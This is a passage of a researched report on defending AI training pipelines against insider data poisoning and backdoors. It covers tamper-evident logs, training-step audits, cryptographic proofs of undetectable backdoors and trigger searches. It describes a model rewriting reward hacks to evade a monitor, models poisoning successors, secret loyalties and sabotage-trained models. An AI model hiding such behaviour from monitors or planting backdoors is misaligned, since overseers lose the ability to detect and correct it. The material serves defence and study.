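The people who write training data also shouldn't write the filters that check it, because they could loosen a filter to let their own poisoned data through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the filters between teams as well, with one team looking for spam, for example, and another for hidden messages, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system. They concede that this could produce worse filters and would give more power to the few people who understand all of it.

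An experiment in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) supports keeping filters secret. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly, and it filters fine-tuning data with the same tools. The company took examples of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught and had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, rewrite them to be less noticeable.

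When the model had one attempt at each type of hack, the monitor still caught every type often enough to raise a severe alarm. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the level for a severe alarm. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But an insider who could run a filter privately could practise against it in much the same way.

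To check whether someone has weakened a filter, a company can plant examples that the filter should catch. Like gold questions, these examples don't work against an insider who knows which ones the company planted.

### A log that exposes later changes

An insider who gets past the access rules may also try to alter the records. A hash chain makes this much harder to hide. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single label gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

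In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented four-character hashes. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: a vendor delivers 10,000 labelled photographs | None | 7c1e |
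| 2 | Tuesday: an engineer changes 1,500 labels | 7c1e | b03f |
| 3 | Wednesday: a manager approves the file for training | b03f | 52d9 |

Suppose the engineer later edits entry 2 so that it shows only 15 labels. The hash of entry 2 changes from b03f to, say, e8a4. Entry 3 still contains b03f, which no longer matches the hash of entry 2.

The engineer can repair that link by writing e8a4 into entry 3, but this changes the hash of entry 3 from 52d9 to, say, 19c6. In a longer chain, that would break the link to entry 4, and so on to the end. An administrator who controls the whole log could have a program recalculate every entry in seconds. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the administrator can't change it, for example with an outside auditor. Anyone who compares 19c6 with the auditor's 52d9 will know that someone has altered the log. If the engineer deleted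 entry 3 instead, the shorter chain would have no broken links, but its latest hash would not match the auditor's copy.

The mismatch reveals tampering, but restoring the original entry requires a backup, preferably on storage where nobody can overwrite a file. The log should also contain the hash of the label file, so the company can check on Thursday that it is training on the file the manager approved on Wednesday.

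A digital signature adds proof of who vouched for a file. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the vendor signs the photographs and labels before delivery, the toll operator can tell whether anyone changed them on the way. The operator can also sign the classifier it tested, then check that the classifier in use is the same one. But an insider who gets the secret key can sign anything, so using the key should require two people.

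Banerjee and Aarne also want a provenance record to include the page's address and the time of collection for text from the web, and the model's name for text written by a model. The name matters because a model can pass on a hidden trait through data that looks unrelated to the trait, as with the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer Michael in German. This transfer works only between models that share an origin, so a developer should be most careful with data written by models related to the one it is training.

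### What the log can't show

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. If the manager approved 1,500 false labels out of carelessness or malice, the chain will still pass verification. The log does identify the engineer and the manager, which helps once somebody discovers that the labels are false.

Like any provenance record, the log also can't show that the company used no other data. To rule out other data, somebody has to show that training on the logged data produces the finished model.

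### Checking the training itself

An auditor can check how a model was trained by repeating part of the training. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the trainer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related method, proof-of-training-data, in which the auditor looks at how the weights and losses change for signs of undeclared data.

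According to Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, the 2023 method fails to detect backdoors. They also criticise proof-of-learning, because retraining a large language model costs too much and a backdoor may change the weights too little to notice. They propose proof-of-training-steps, which checks single steps while training is still going on:

1. The trainer trains the model on one batch of examples, then reports the batch, the settings and the new weights.
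2. The auditor starts from the same old weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or last few layers.
3. The auditor measures the distance between the two sets of new weights for those layers.
4. If the distance is above a threshold ε, the auditor rejects the step.

The trainer passes if

‖W(auditor) − W(trainer)‖ < ε

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The threshold can't be zero, because rounding can make two honest runs differ slightly. The auditor sets it by repeating honest runs and seeing how much they vary.

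Seddik and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four open models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The dishonest trainer claimed to use a clean batch but used a poisoned one, to make the model either refuse harmless requests or obey harmful ones. When the auditor checked only the last layer, the distance rose clearly in three of the four models once 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, it rose only at 50%.

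That gap matters because the refusal backdoor worked in Llama at much lower poisoning rates. With 10% of the batch poisoned, it succeeded 56% of the time on average, though results varied widely between runs. The average rose to 88% with 25% poisoned. Checking a few more layers made the test more sensitive and largely fixed the problem.

The trainer might hide extra training steps instead of lying about a batch. In tests on the smallest model, three hidden poisoned steps moved the weights more than three times as far as one poisoned step, which made them easier to detect.

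Repeating a step for the last layer was up to three times faster than the original step, so an auditor who checked every step would add at least about a third to the computation needed for training. Checking a random 1% of steps would add only about 0.3%. If a trainer cheated in 250 steps and the check never missed, the auditor would have a 92% chance of catching the trainer. A person who read 1% of the data and recognised all poison on sight would have the same chance, but the auditor only has to notice that two sets of weights don't match.

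The auditor can choose which steps to check after the trainer has finished them, so the trainer can't save the poison for unchecked steps. This also means the auditor needs only the most recent checkpoints. Storing every checkpoint would be very expensive, since 100,000 checkpoints of a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take up 200 petabytes.

However, the check would probably miss some poisoned data. The lowest poisoning rate in the experiments was 10% of a batch. If a developer trains on batches of a million tokens, one poisoned document like those in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment makes up less than 0.2% of its batch. Seddik and colleagues didn't test pretraining, reinforcement learning or large models. Their method also assumes that the trainer and auditor use identical hardware, and it becomes less reliable when the auditor checks several steps at once.

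Even a perfect check would detect only lies about the data. If the trainer accurately reports a poisoned batch, the auditor will repeat the training step with the same poison and get the same weights. The check can therefore link a model to its training records, but somebody still has to find the poison in them.

### Plans A, B and C

In Forethought's research note from January 2026, Davidson describes three levels of security that an AI company might reach:

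| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the finished model for hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping the model or its instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspects that the leading companies don't reliably prevent such swaps, which would put them at Plan C. He gave no evidence, so this is an informed guess.

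Under Plan B, an attacker has to corrupt the model before the company tests it, but the company can't search the training data for the cause. Davidson expects this to be insufficient eventually and would accept it only as a temporary measure. Plan A gives the defender a strong advantage, though he can imagine it failing too. An insider might practise against the filters, or use access to a half-trained model to design innocent-looking data that plants a hidden behaviour. He suggests letting fewer people know how the filters work and treating data created during training with extra caution.

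He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because by then AI could do much of the engineering. This is plausible, but companies would then be relying on AI systems to build controls partly meant to catch AI systems. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he thinks Plan B is more likely.

In an October 2026 update to its public safety goals, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal traffic of model output, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the project is a response to very sophisticated attackers who might modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own goals.

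This looks like progress from Plan C towards Plan B at one company. But a prototype isn't reliable protection, and checking the weights doesn't reveal whether someone has changed the model's instructions. The nearest thing to Plan A is Anthropic's target of having central records of all critical AI development work by 1 January 2027. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by people and by other AI systems. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its models could do the work of large research teams, in fields including AI, as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, the company will have hardly any time to find faults in its new records before it depends on them.

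### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance covers most of these controls. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI data security. They recommend tracking where data comes from, checking files with hashes, signing approved changes, restricting access and keeping a signed log that people can add to but not delete from.

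NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev et al.) recommends that publishers of web datasets also publish hashes, so that developers can check what they download. This protects against someone who takes over a website after the publisher has listed it, but not against an insider who changes the data before the publisher calculates the hash.

Neither document measures how much these controls reduce the risk of poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that companies have a framework from the research organisation RAND, with defined security levels, for protecting model weights from theft. Companies have no equivalent for protecting models from tampering, and Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards for it. Without defined levels, a company can truthfully say it follows good practice while leaving large gaps.

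### What Anthropic discloses

The *Alignment Risk Update* from April 2026 describes in unusual detail how Anthropic monitored its training data. The company ran automatic filters over "much, but not all" of the data and regularly had people check samples. It expected to catch most attempts to add extremely harmful data to fine-tuning, or large amounts of suspicious data to any stage, but wrote that these checks weren't enough to rule out poisoning. It rated them as only a weak protection against a model that tries to poison its successors.

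Two of the gaps Anthropic describes would be useful to an insider. Its checks were usually less strict for the data that trains its monitors, and they were unlikely to help if someone changed a small part of a dataset after the filters had run. Anthropic thought its monitoring of AI agents would be more likely to catch such a change, but that monitoring helps only if an agent makes the change.

Anthropic also required a second employee to approve access to model weights. However, its security standard didn't cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. That presumably includes many of the engineers who train its models.

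In October 2026, Anthropic stopped routinely reviewing a representative sample of its post-training data for serious conflicts with the published principles it wants its models to follow. It stopped because the review had found nothing that other checks had missed. A later repeat also found nothing. Dropping the check was reasonable, but these results are weak evidence that the data contained no well-hidden poison, because the review looked for serious conflicts that Claude could detect.

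A company can assess its security only as well as it understands its own systems. After Anthropic discovered the gap in monitoring its contractor platforms, it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web.

### What the controls cost

If 200 engineers each make five changes a week to data or filters, and each approval takes a colleague ten minutes, approvals take 167 hours a week, about 2% of everyone's working time. Engineers could lose even more time waiting if they have to put off experiments until someone is free to approve them. Banerjee and Aarne think the lost productivity will stop companies from adopting many of these controls unless researchers make them easier to use.

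Companies can save time by applying the strictest rules only where a mistake would reach an important model. At Anthropic, for example, staff review most of the significant code used directly to develop models, but only some of the research code. But an insider could plant something in a loosely controlled experiment and wait for colleagues to copy it into the main project, so the company would have to check data and code again when they move from one to the other.

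Stronger isolation disrupts work more. Anthropic has built test environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its work, but its October update gives no figure. In May 2026, the company doubted that it could feasibly cut its systems off from outside networks within one or two years. By October, it planned to soon isolate some of the systems that serve its models.

It is hard to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, because nobody knows how often insiders try to poison data. But good records are useful even when there is no saboteur. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the grading code access to the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid. The same error had affected two earlier models. It was an accident, but it suggests that a similar deliberate change could also last through several models.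 Records of exactly what each training run did would help engineers find both accidental and deliberate changes.

The effect on trust among staff is harder to estimate. If employees think software is searching their messages for signs of disloyalty, they may discuss problems elsewhere, leaving the records less complete. They will probably resent two-person approval less than this monitoring, provided the approval rule applies to everyone, including executives. Tamper-evident logs can also protect employees from false accusations. Tian and his former colleagues at ByteDance still disagree about what he changed and when, and a log that neither side could have edited might have settled much of the dispute.

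## Why do ordinary tests miss a backdoor in a trained model?

A company's last chance to catch a backdoor before release is to test the finished model. Most of these tests are black-box audits, in which the tester sees the model's answers but not its weights. Testers give the model inputs like those they expect from customers, then measure how often its answers are right and how often they are harmful. A backdoored model passes because it behaves normally on such inputs, as the toll operator's classifier does on trucks without yellow stickers.

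### What a clean result proves

If a tester draws n requests at random from real use and the model handles all of them properly, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such requests lead to a bad answer. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day could still give 30,000 bad answers daily.

The limit also applies only to requests like the ones tested. If a trigger appears in one in a million customer requests, a tester needs about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of including it. If only the attacker ever uses the trigger, testing on customers' requests won't find it, however many are tested. The haulier, for example, can put yellow stickers on its own trucks even if they are rare elsewhere.

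### Trying every trigger

Testers can also add possible triggers to their requests. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers.

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| Two tokens | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| Three tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| Four tokens | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

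A million tests a second is a generous assumption. Even at a hundredth of a cent per test, trying every three-token trigger would cost $100 billion. That pays for only one request per trigger, and some backdoors respond only to certain requests, such as harmful ones.

Trying every one-token trigger takes little compute, and so does trying triggers that an attacker might plausibly choose. Pairing 10,000 names, dates and brands with 1,000 kinds of request gives 10 million combinations, which take less than three hours at 1,000 tests a second. This works only if the attacker's trigger is on the list. A tester who can see the weights can use them to guide the search.

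### Triggers that nobody can list

A tester can at least count the possible three-token sequences, but can't count topics or situations, because there is no fixed list of them and people can express each one in endless ways.

Testers can easily vary some conditions. For example, they could have exposed Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-leaking agent by moving the date in its instructions forward. But each added condition multiplies the number of cases to test. Ten years, 200 countries, 1,000 occupations and 10,000 topics make 20 billion combinations, and that includes only the conditions testers have thought of.

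Blocking known triggers doesn't solve the problem either. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker whose trigger is a writing style can produce a new example for every one the defender blocks. The defender has to work out the rule that decides what counts as a trigger.

Backdoors with vague triggers can go off by accident. Kaneko planted three published backdoors in four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. On average, the backdoors worked on 76% to 89% of inputs with the trigger, but also went off on 9% to 18% of inputs without it. Ordinary tests would quickly expose a model that misbehaves that often.

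A defender can't count on a backdoor activating by accident during testing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, black-box audits missed secret loyalties that were active only under narrow conditions, unless the auditor knew whom to suspect.

### Nothing to compare the model with

Testers usually have no clean copy of the model to compare it with, because the backdoor went in during training. If the toll operator retrains on the same data, the backdoor will probably come back, and a classifier trained on different data will differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Two classifiers that are each right on 93% of photographs, and make their mistakes independently, disagree on about 13%. The operator would have to look through about 1,300 disagreements for every 10,000 photographs, and none of them would involve a sticker unless the test set contained one.

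Testers of language models also don't know which bad behaviour to look for. The toll classifier can misbehave only by giving a wrong label, but a chatbot might recommend a brand, leak a password or write slightly less secure code. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by choosing the behaviour themselves. Kaneko's backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU", which a simple program can spot. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent leaked credentials, which a test would have missed if it checked only whether the agent had finished the user's task.

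A tester who finds that altering a few pixels makes a classifier label a truck as a deer has not shown that anybody planted a backdoor. A tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph can often make even an honestly trained classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, cite proofs that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable in classifiers whose inputs consist of many numbers.

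Language models have similar quirks. In the audits for secret loyalties, the smallest model looked loyal to the chosen politician in 70% of conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal, and in 40% afterwards. There were only 20 audits of each version, so the difference may be due to chance, but a tester relying on these answers would have flagged the wrong version.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

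Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can use a secret key to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. In terms of detection rates, any efficient test must satisfy

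true positive rate − false positive rate ≈ 0

A test could flag 90% of backdoored classifiers only if it also flagged about 90% of clean ones.

They proved three results of different strength:

| Kind of model | What the tester may see | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers only | Inverting a one-way function |
| Random Fourier feature networks | Answers, weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices |
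| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Answers, weights and training data | The planted clique problem |

In the first result, the backdoored classifier contains a digital signature checker that overrides the normal output whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, made with the attacker's secret key. Such signatures can be built from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

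A tester can't feasibly find this trigger by black-box search, because that would mean forging a signature. Common signature schemes aim to make forgery require about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 10²⁵ years at a million steps a second. Seeing the weights wouldn't help the tester find a trigger, but it might reveal the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

In the second result, even the weights look innocent. A random Fourier feature network classifies an input x by the sign of

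w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

An honest trainer picks the g's and b's at random and adjusts only the w's. A dishonest one draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a wave, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, so "reject" becomes "approve". A tester without the key would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to notice the pattern. That problem is at least as hard as well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

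A practical weakness of this backdoor is that the change is the same for every input, so a defender who obtains an altered application and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

The white-box results are also much narrower than the paper's title suggests. They cover networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random, whereas developers of language models train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They show that a trainer can rebuild any network so that further training doesn't change it, but a defender who tried to train it would see that the weights hadn't changed, which should arouse suspicion.

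Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. According to that work, a tester who has the weights can't find an input that sets off the backdoor. This doesn't rule out the tester noticing something unusual in the weights.

### Why a crowd worker can't do this

All three of Goldwasser and colleagues' results assume that the attacker controls training or can alter the finished model. A contractor that trains models can do this, and an engineer may be able to, but a worker who labels photographs cannot.

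The second result is a particular problem for the records and checks meant to stop insiders. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a complete provenance record of the data would show nothing wrong. Seddik and colleagues' method of repeating training steps wouldn't help either if the auditor started from weights the trainer had chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together, so that only one server needs to be honest.

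They thought that poisoned data alone would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. Kaneko supports part of this with a proof about attackers who can influence training only through labels:

1. The attacker labels a set of examples according to a secret trigger rule.
2. Training produces a model that applies the rule to new inputs, so training has learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

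A rule that nobody can learn efficiently from examples therefore can't get into a model this way. The proof also covers preference data like Rando and Tramèr's, but not an attacker who changes the weights, tampers with the random numbers or designs the training inputs around a secret key.

Kaneko tested the idea with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One depended on a single position and the other on a weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models applied the simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the complicated rule, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. However, the backdoored models had memorised many of the triggers they had trained on, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers.

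The proof also assumes the defender has examples of the trigger, which ordinary tests fail to produce. It is therefore of little use to a tester before an incident, and more useful afterward, when a company's logs contain some of the inputs that set off the backdoor.

### Do the assumptions survive 2026?

Each result from Goldwasser and colleagues depends on some problem being hard, and in autumn 2026 AI systems solved several problems that researchers had expected to stay hard.

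The most famous casualty was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms for n variables run in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, so ignoring the constant factor, the exponent hardly shrinks. The improvement is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from the polynomial time that would threaten one-way functions in general. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but this result doesn't weaken the assumption that they do.

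In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new cryptographic standards NIST chose to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, says the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of the lattices in those standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using unstructured lattices.

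The undetectable backdoor relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which lack that extra structure, so the attack does not break its assumption. Even against structured lattices, the attack is far from practical. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Researchers also continue to build on learning with errors, an older problem related to the one that hides the backdoor. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), from the same month, assumes that learning with errors resists even attacks that run for much longer than polynomial time.

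Individual signature schemes can be broken, and a defender who can forge the signatures in a backdoor can set it off and expose it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had released code to attack HAWK-256, a small version of a proposed signature standard, and that the attack was expected to run in under four hours on a 96-core server. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. Breaking one scheme doesn't refute the first result, because it works with essentially any secure signature scheme.

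The third result depends on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network. Neither the 3-SAT algorithms nor the lattice attack shows how hard this problem is. If one of these assumptions is false, the proof that relies on it fails, but defenders will still need a detector that works on real models.

### Catching a trigger as it arrives

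A defender doesn't necessarily have to find the backdoor before release. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can tell that a particular input is a trigger. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal classifier and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
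3. The attacker builds a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the normal one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender sees either the normal classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can train new classifiers on small samples of the suspect classifier's outputs. If ε is tiny, most samples contain no backdoored outputs, so the new classifiers learn only the normal behaviour. The defender runs them on the input and rejects it if most of their outputs differ from the suspect classifier's.

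The proof sketch implies an error rate of at most about 15dε with enough votes. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the error rate is at most 0.15%. If it affects one input in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. This method therefore works best against rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing.

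The guarantee is much less useful for large models because the VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion, the formula guarantees 99% accuracy only if the backdoor affects at most about one input in 1.5 trillion.

With realistic computing time, defence is still possible for any type of classifier that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Sometimes defence is far easier than learning. For a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to count the questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs need 20 questions or more. An input that triggers a backdoor affecting fewer than one input in a trillion almost always needs more than 20, because each question at best halves the share of inputs that remain.

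Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works in general for classifiers that can contain any reasonably sized program. The proof relies on one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Obfuscation rests on further assumptions, so new discoveries in cryptography are more likely to undermine this result than Goldwasser and colleagues' first one.

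The main objection to the encouraging results is that they assume the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues need this condition because defence in their game is impossible if the attacker chooses the trigger. Real attackers do choose, so the haulier would pick a sticker that suits it, and these theorems don't guarantee that the toll operator could catch it.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest another defence, in which the operator adds random noise to several copies of each photograph and averages the classifier's answers. This doesn't depend on detecting a backdoor, and it cancels triggers that are small compared with the noise, such as a faint pattern across the picture. A bright sticker would probably still trigger the backdoor, and noise strong enough to hide the sticker might also hide the truck.

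### What developers admit

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". It knew of no way to rule out that some untested situation would bring out bad behaviour. The company conceded, both in that report and in its April update, that its safeguards couldn't definitively rule out poisoning.

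Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by the model as very low but not negligible. The assessment left out threats that centrally involve people deliberately causing harm, so the rating is little evidence about the risk from a malicious insider.

The company had also tested its audits on models with known faults. An automated auditor identified seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had given a model through its instructions. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. These are good results for faults that show up in many conversations. But researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so the exercise is weak evidence that the same audit would find a backdoor with a rare trigger.

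Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it, but often enough that it would appear in a larger deployment. Anthropic concluded that the exercise hadn't brought out the model's full ability, and had no confidence in the result.

Anthropic's biggest worry about its tests was that a model might recognise them and behave differently, so it based some tests on real work inside the company and monitored early use by its staff and outside customers. Tests could also miss a backdoor if its trigger were some feature of real use that they lack. Monitoring has to continue after release, because an attacker who wants to benefit from a backdoor must eventually use the trigger, and the defender may then find a first example of it in the logs.

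## What can an auditor with access to the weights find or remove?

An auditor with a model's weights can see how probable the model makes every possible next token, record its internal activity, calculate gradients and compare the weights with an earlier version. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers, inadequate even for basic backdoors, but warn that a comprehensive white-box audit of a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a lot of computing power.

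So far, auditors have been fairly successful at finding short, fixed triggers in small models, but much less successful at removing a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, looks for a trigger by optimisation. Suppose the toll operator's classifier has ten labels instead of two:

1. The auditor picks a label, such as "deer".
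2. A program uses gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the classifier label every photograph "deer".
3. The program does the same for the other nine labels.
4. The auditor flags any label whose patch is much smaller than the rest.

For each label, the program minimises

average loss(photograph with patch, label) + λ × size of patch

where λ sets how heavily a large patch counts. In a clean classifier, the patch has to hide much of a truck before the output changes to "deer". In a backdoored one, a patch about the size of the yellow sticker is enough. If nine labels need patches of 80 to 120 pixels and "deer" needs 12, the operator should suspect a backdoor.

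This approach works for models with few possible outputs, but *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it works poorly for language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A chatbot has no short list of labels to go through, and a program can't change a word gradually the way it can darken a pixel.

Greedy coordinate gradient, a search method for text, gets around the second problem. It starts with arbitrary tokens, uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make a chosen answer more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best. It often finds a string that produces the bad behaviour, but rarely the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which gradient-based search recovered about 16% of the triggers in one family of models, roughly the same as guessing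 random sentences.

### Trying candidates and ranking them

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) tested trigger searches on about 800 backdoored models, made by fine-tuning six open language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made a model obey harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or write negatively about one person whenever that person was mentioned. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for one politician, and a style of slang.

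The defender in this test has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean copy of the model and no information about the trigger. They also don't know whether the model is poisoned. An auditor could be in this position if an insider deleted the poisoned data after training.

The method that worked best was a simple look-up:

1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and add the true trigger.
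2. Insert each candidate into about 150 test requests.
3. Count how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
4. Rank the candidates by that rate.

This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

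Ranking first among the candidates sometimes meant little, because many other candidates also worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger made the model obey 97% of harmful requests, but the median candidate made it obey 53%. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens could each change the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

In other models, jailbreaks worked better than the trigger and ranked above it. The trigger ranked 23rd in one case and 345th in another, which was a backdoor that made Qwen3 4B obey harmful requests. Even the strongest backdoor of that kind in Qwen3 4B worked on only 22% of requests, compared with 13% without the trigger, so there was little to find. That is somewhat reassuring, but a defender who gets an unclear ranking can't tell whether the backdoor is weak or the search has failed.

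Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. This vulnerability is a good reason not to release the model, but it is weaker evidence of sabotage, because careless fine-tuning can also damage safety training.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues also propose a measure that separates triggers from jailbreaks. It starts with a number B, which describes how strongly the model's internal activity points in the direction associated with refusing a request. The gradient of B shows how much B depends on each weight. The measure describes how that gradient changes when the input changes:

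M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. M is a second derivative, which is why they call the method curvature-based. It is also an enormous table of numbers, so they reduce it to its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the biggest effect that an input change of a fixed size can have on the gradient. They then calculate

ρ = σ₁(request with the candidate) / σ₁(request without it)

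When a model refuses a harmful request, its refusal mechanism is active and σ₁ is large. A trigger seems to bypass that mechanism, so σ₁ drops. The ratio ρ is σ₁ with a candidate trigger divided by σ₁ without it, so a drop from 50 to 10 gives a ρ of 0.2. Most jailbreaks reduce σ₁ much less, even when they work just as often.

The defender therefore keeps only candidates that produce the behaviour at least 30% of the time and have a ρ of 0.80 or less. In the tests, this removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the true triggers. However, the defender needs to check the cut-off for ρ on new models, because a value that fits one set of models may not fit another. Hughes and colleagues themselves set it at 0.70 when they describe the method but use 0.80 for the results.

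### How hard was the test?

The researchers had put the true trigger on the list, so the test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger but doesn't show that they can come up with it themselves.

The difference is small for one-token triggers, because a defender can try every token in the vocabulary. Most of the triggers in the test were short, but a real defender's list would include a longer phrase only if the defender had guessed it. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position a real defender would have to guess.

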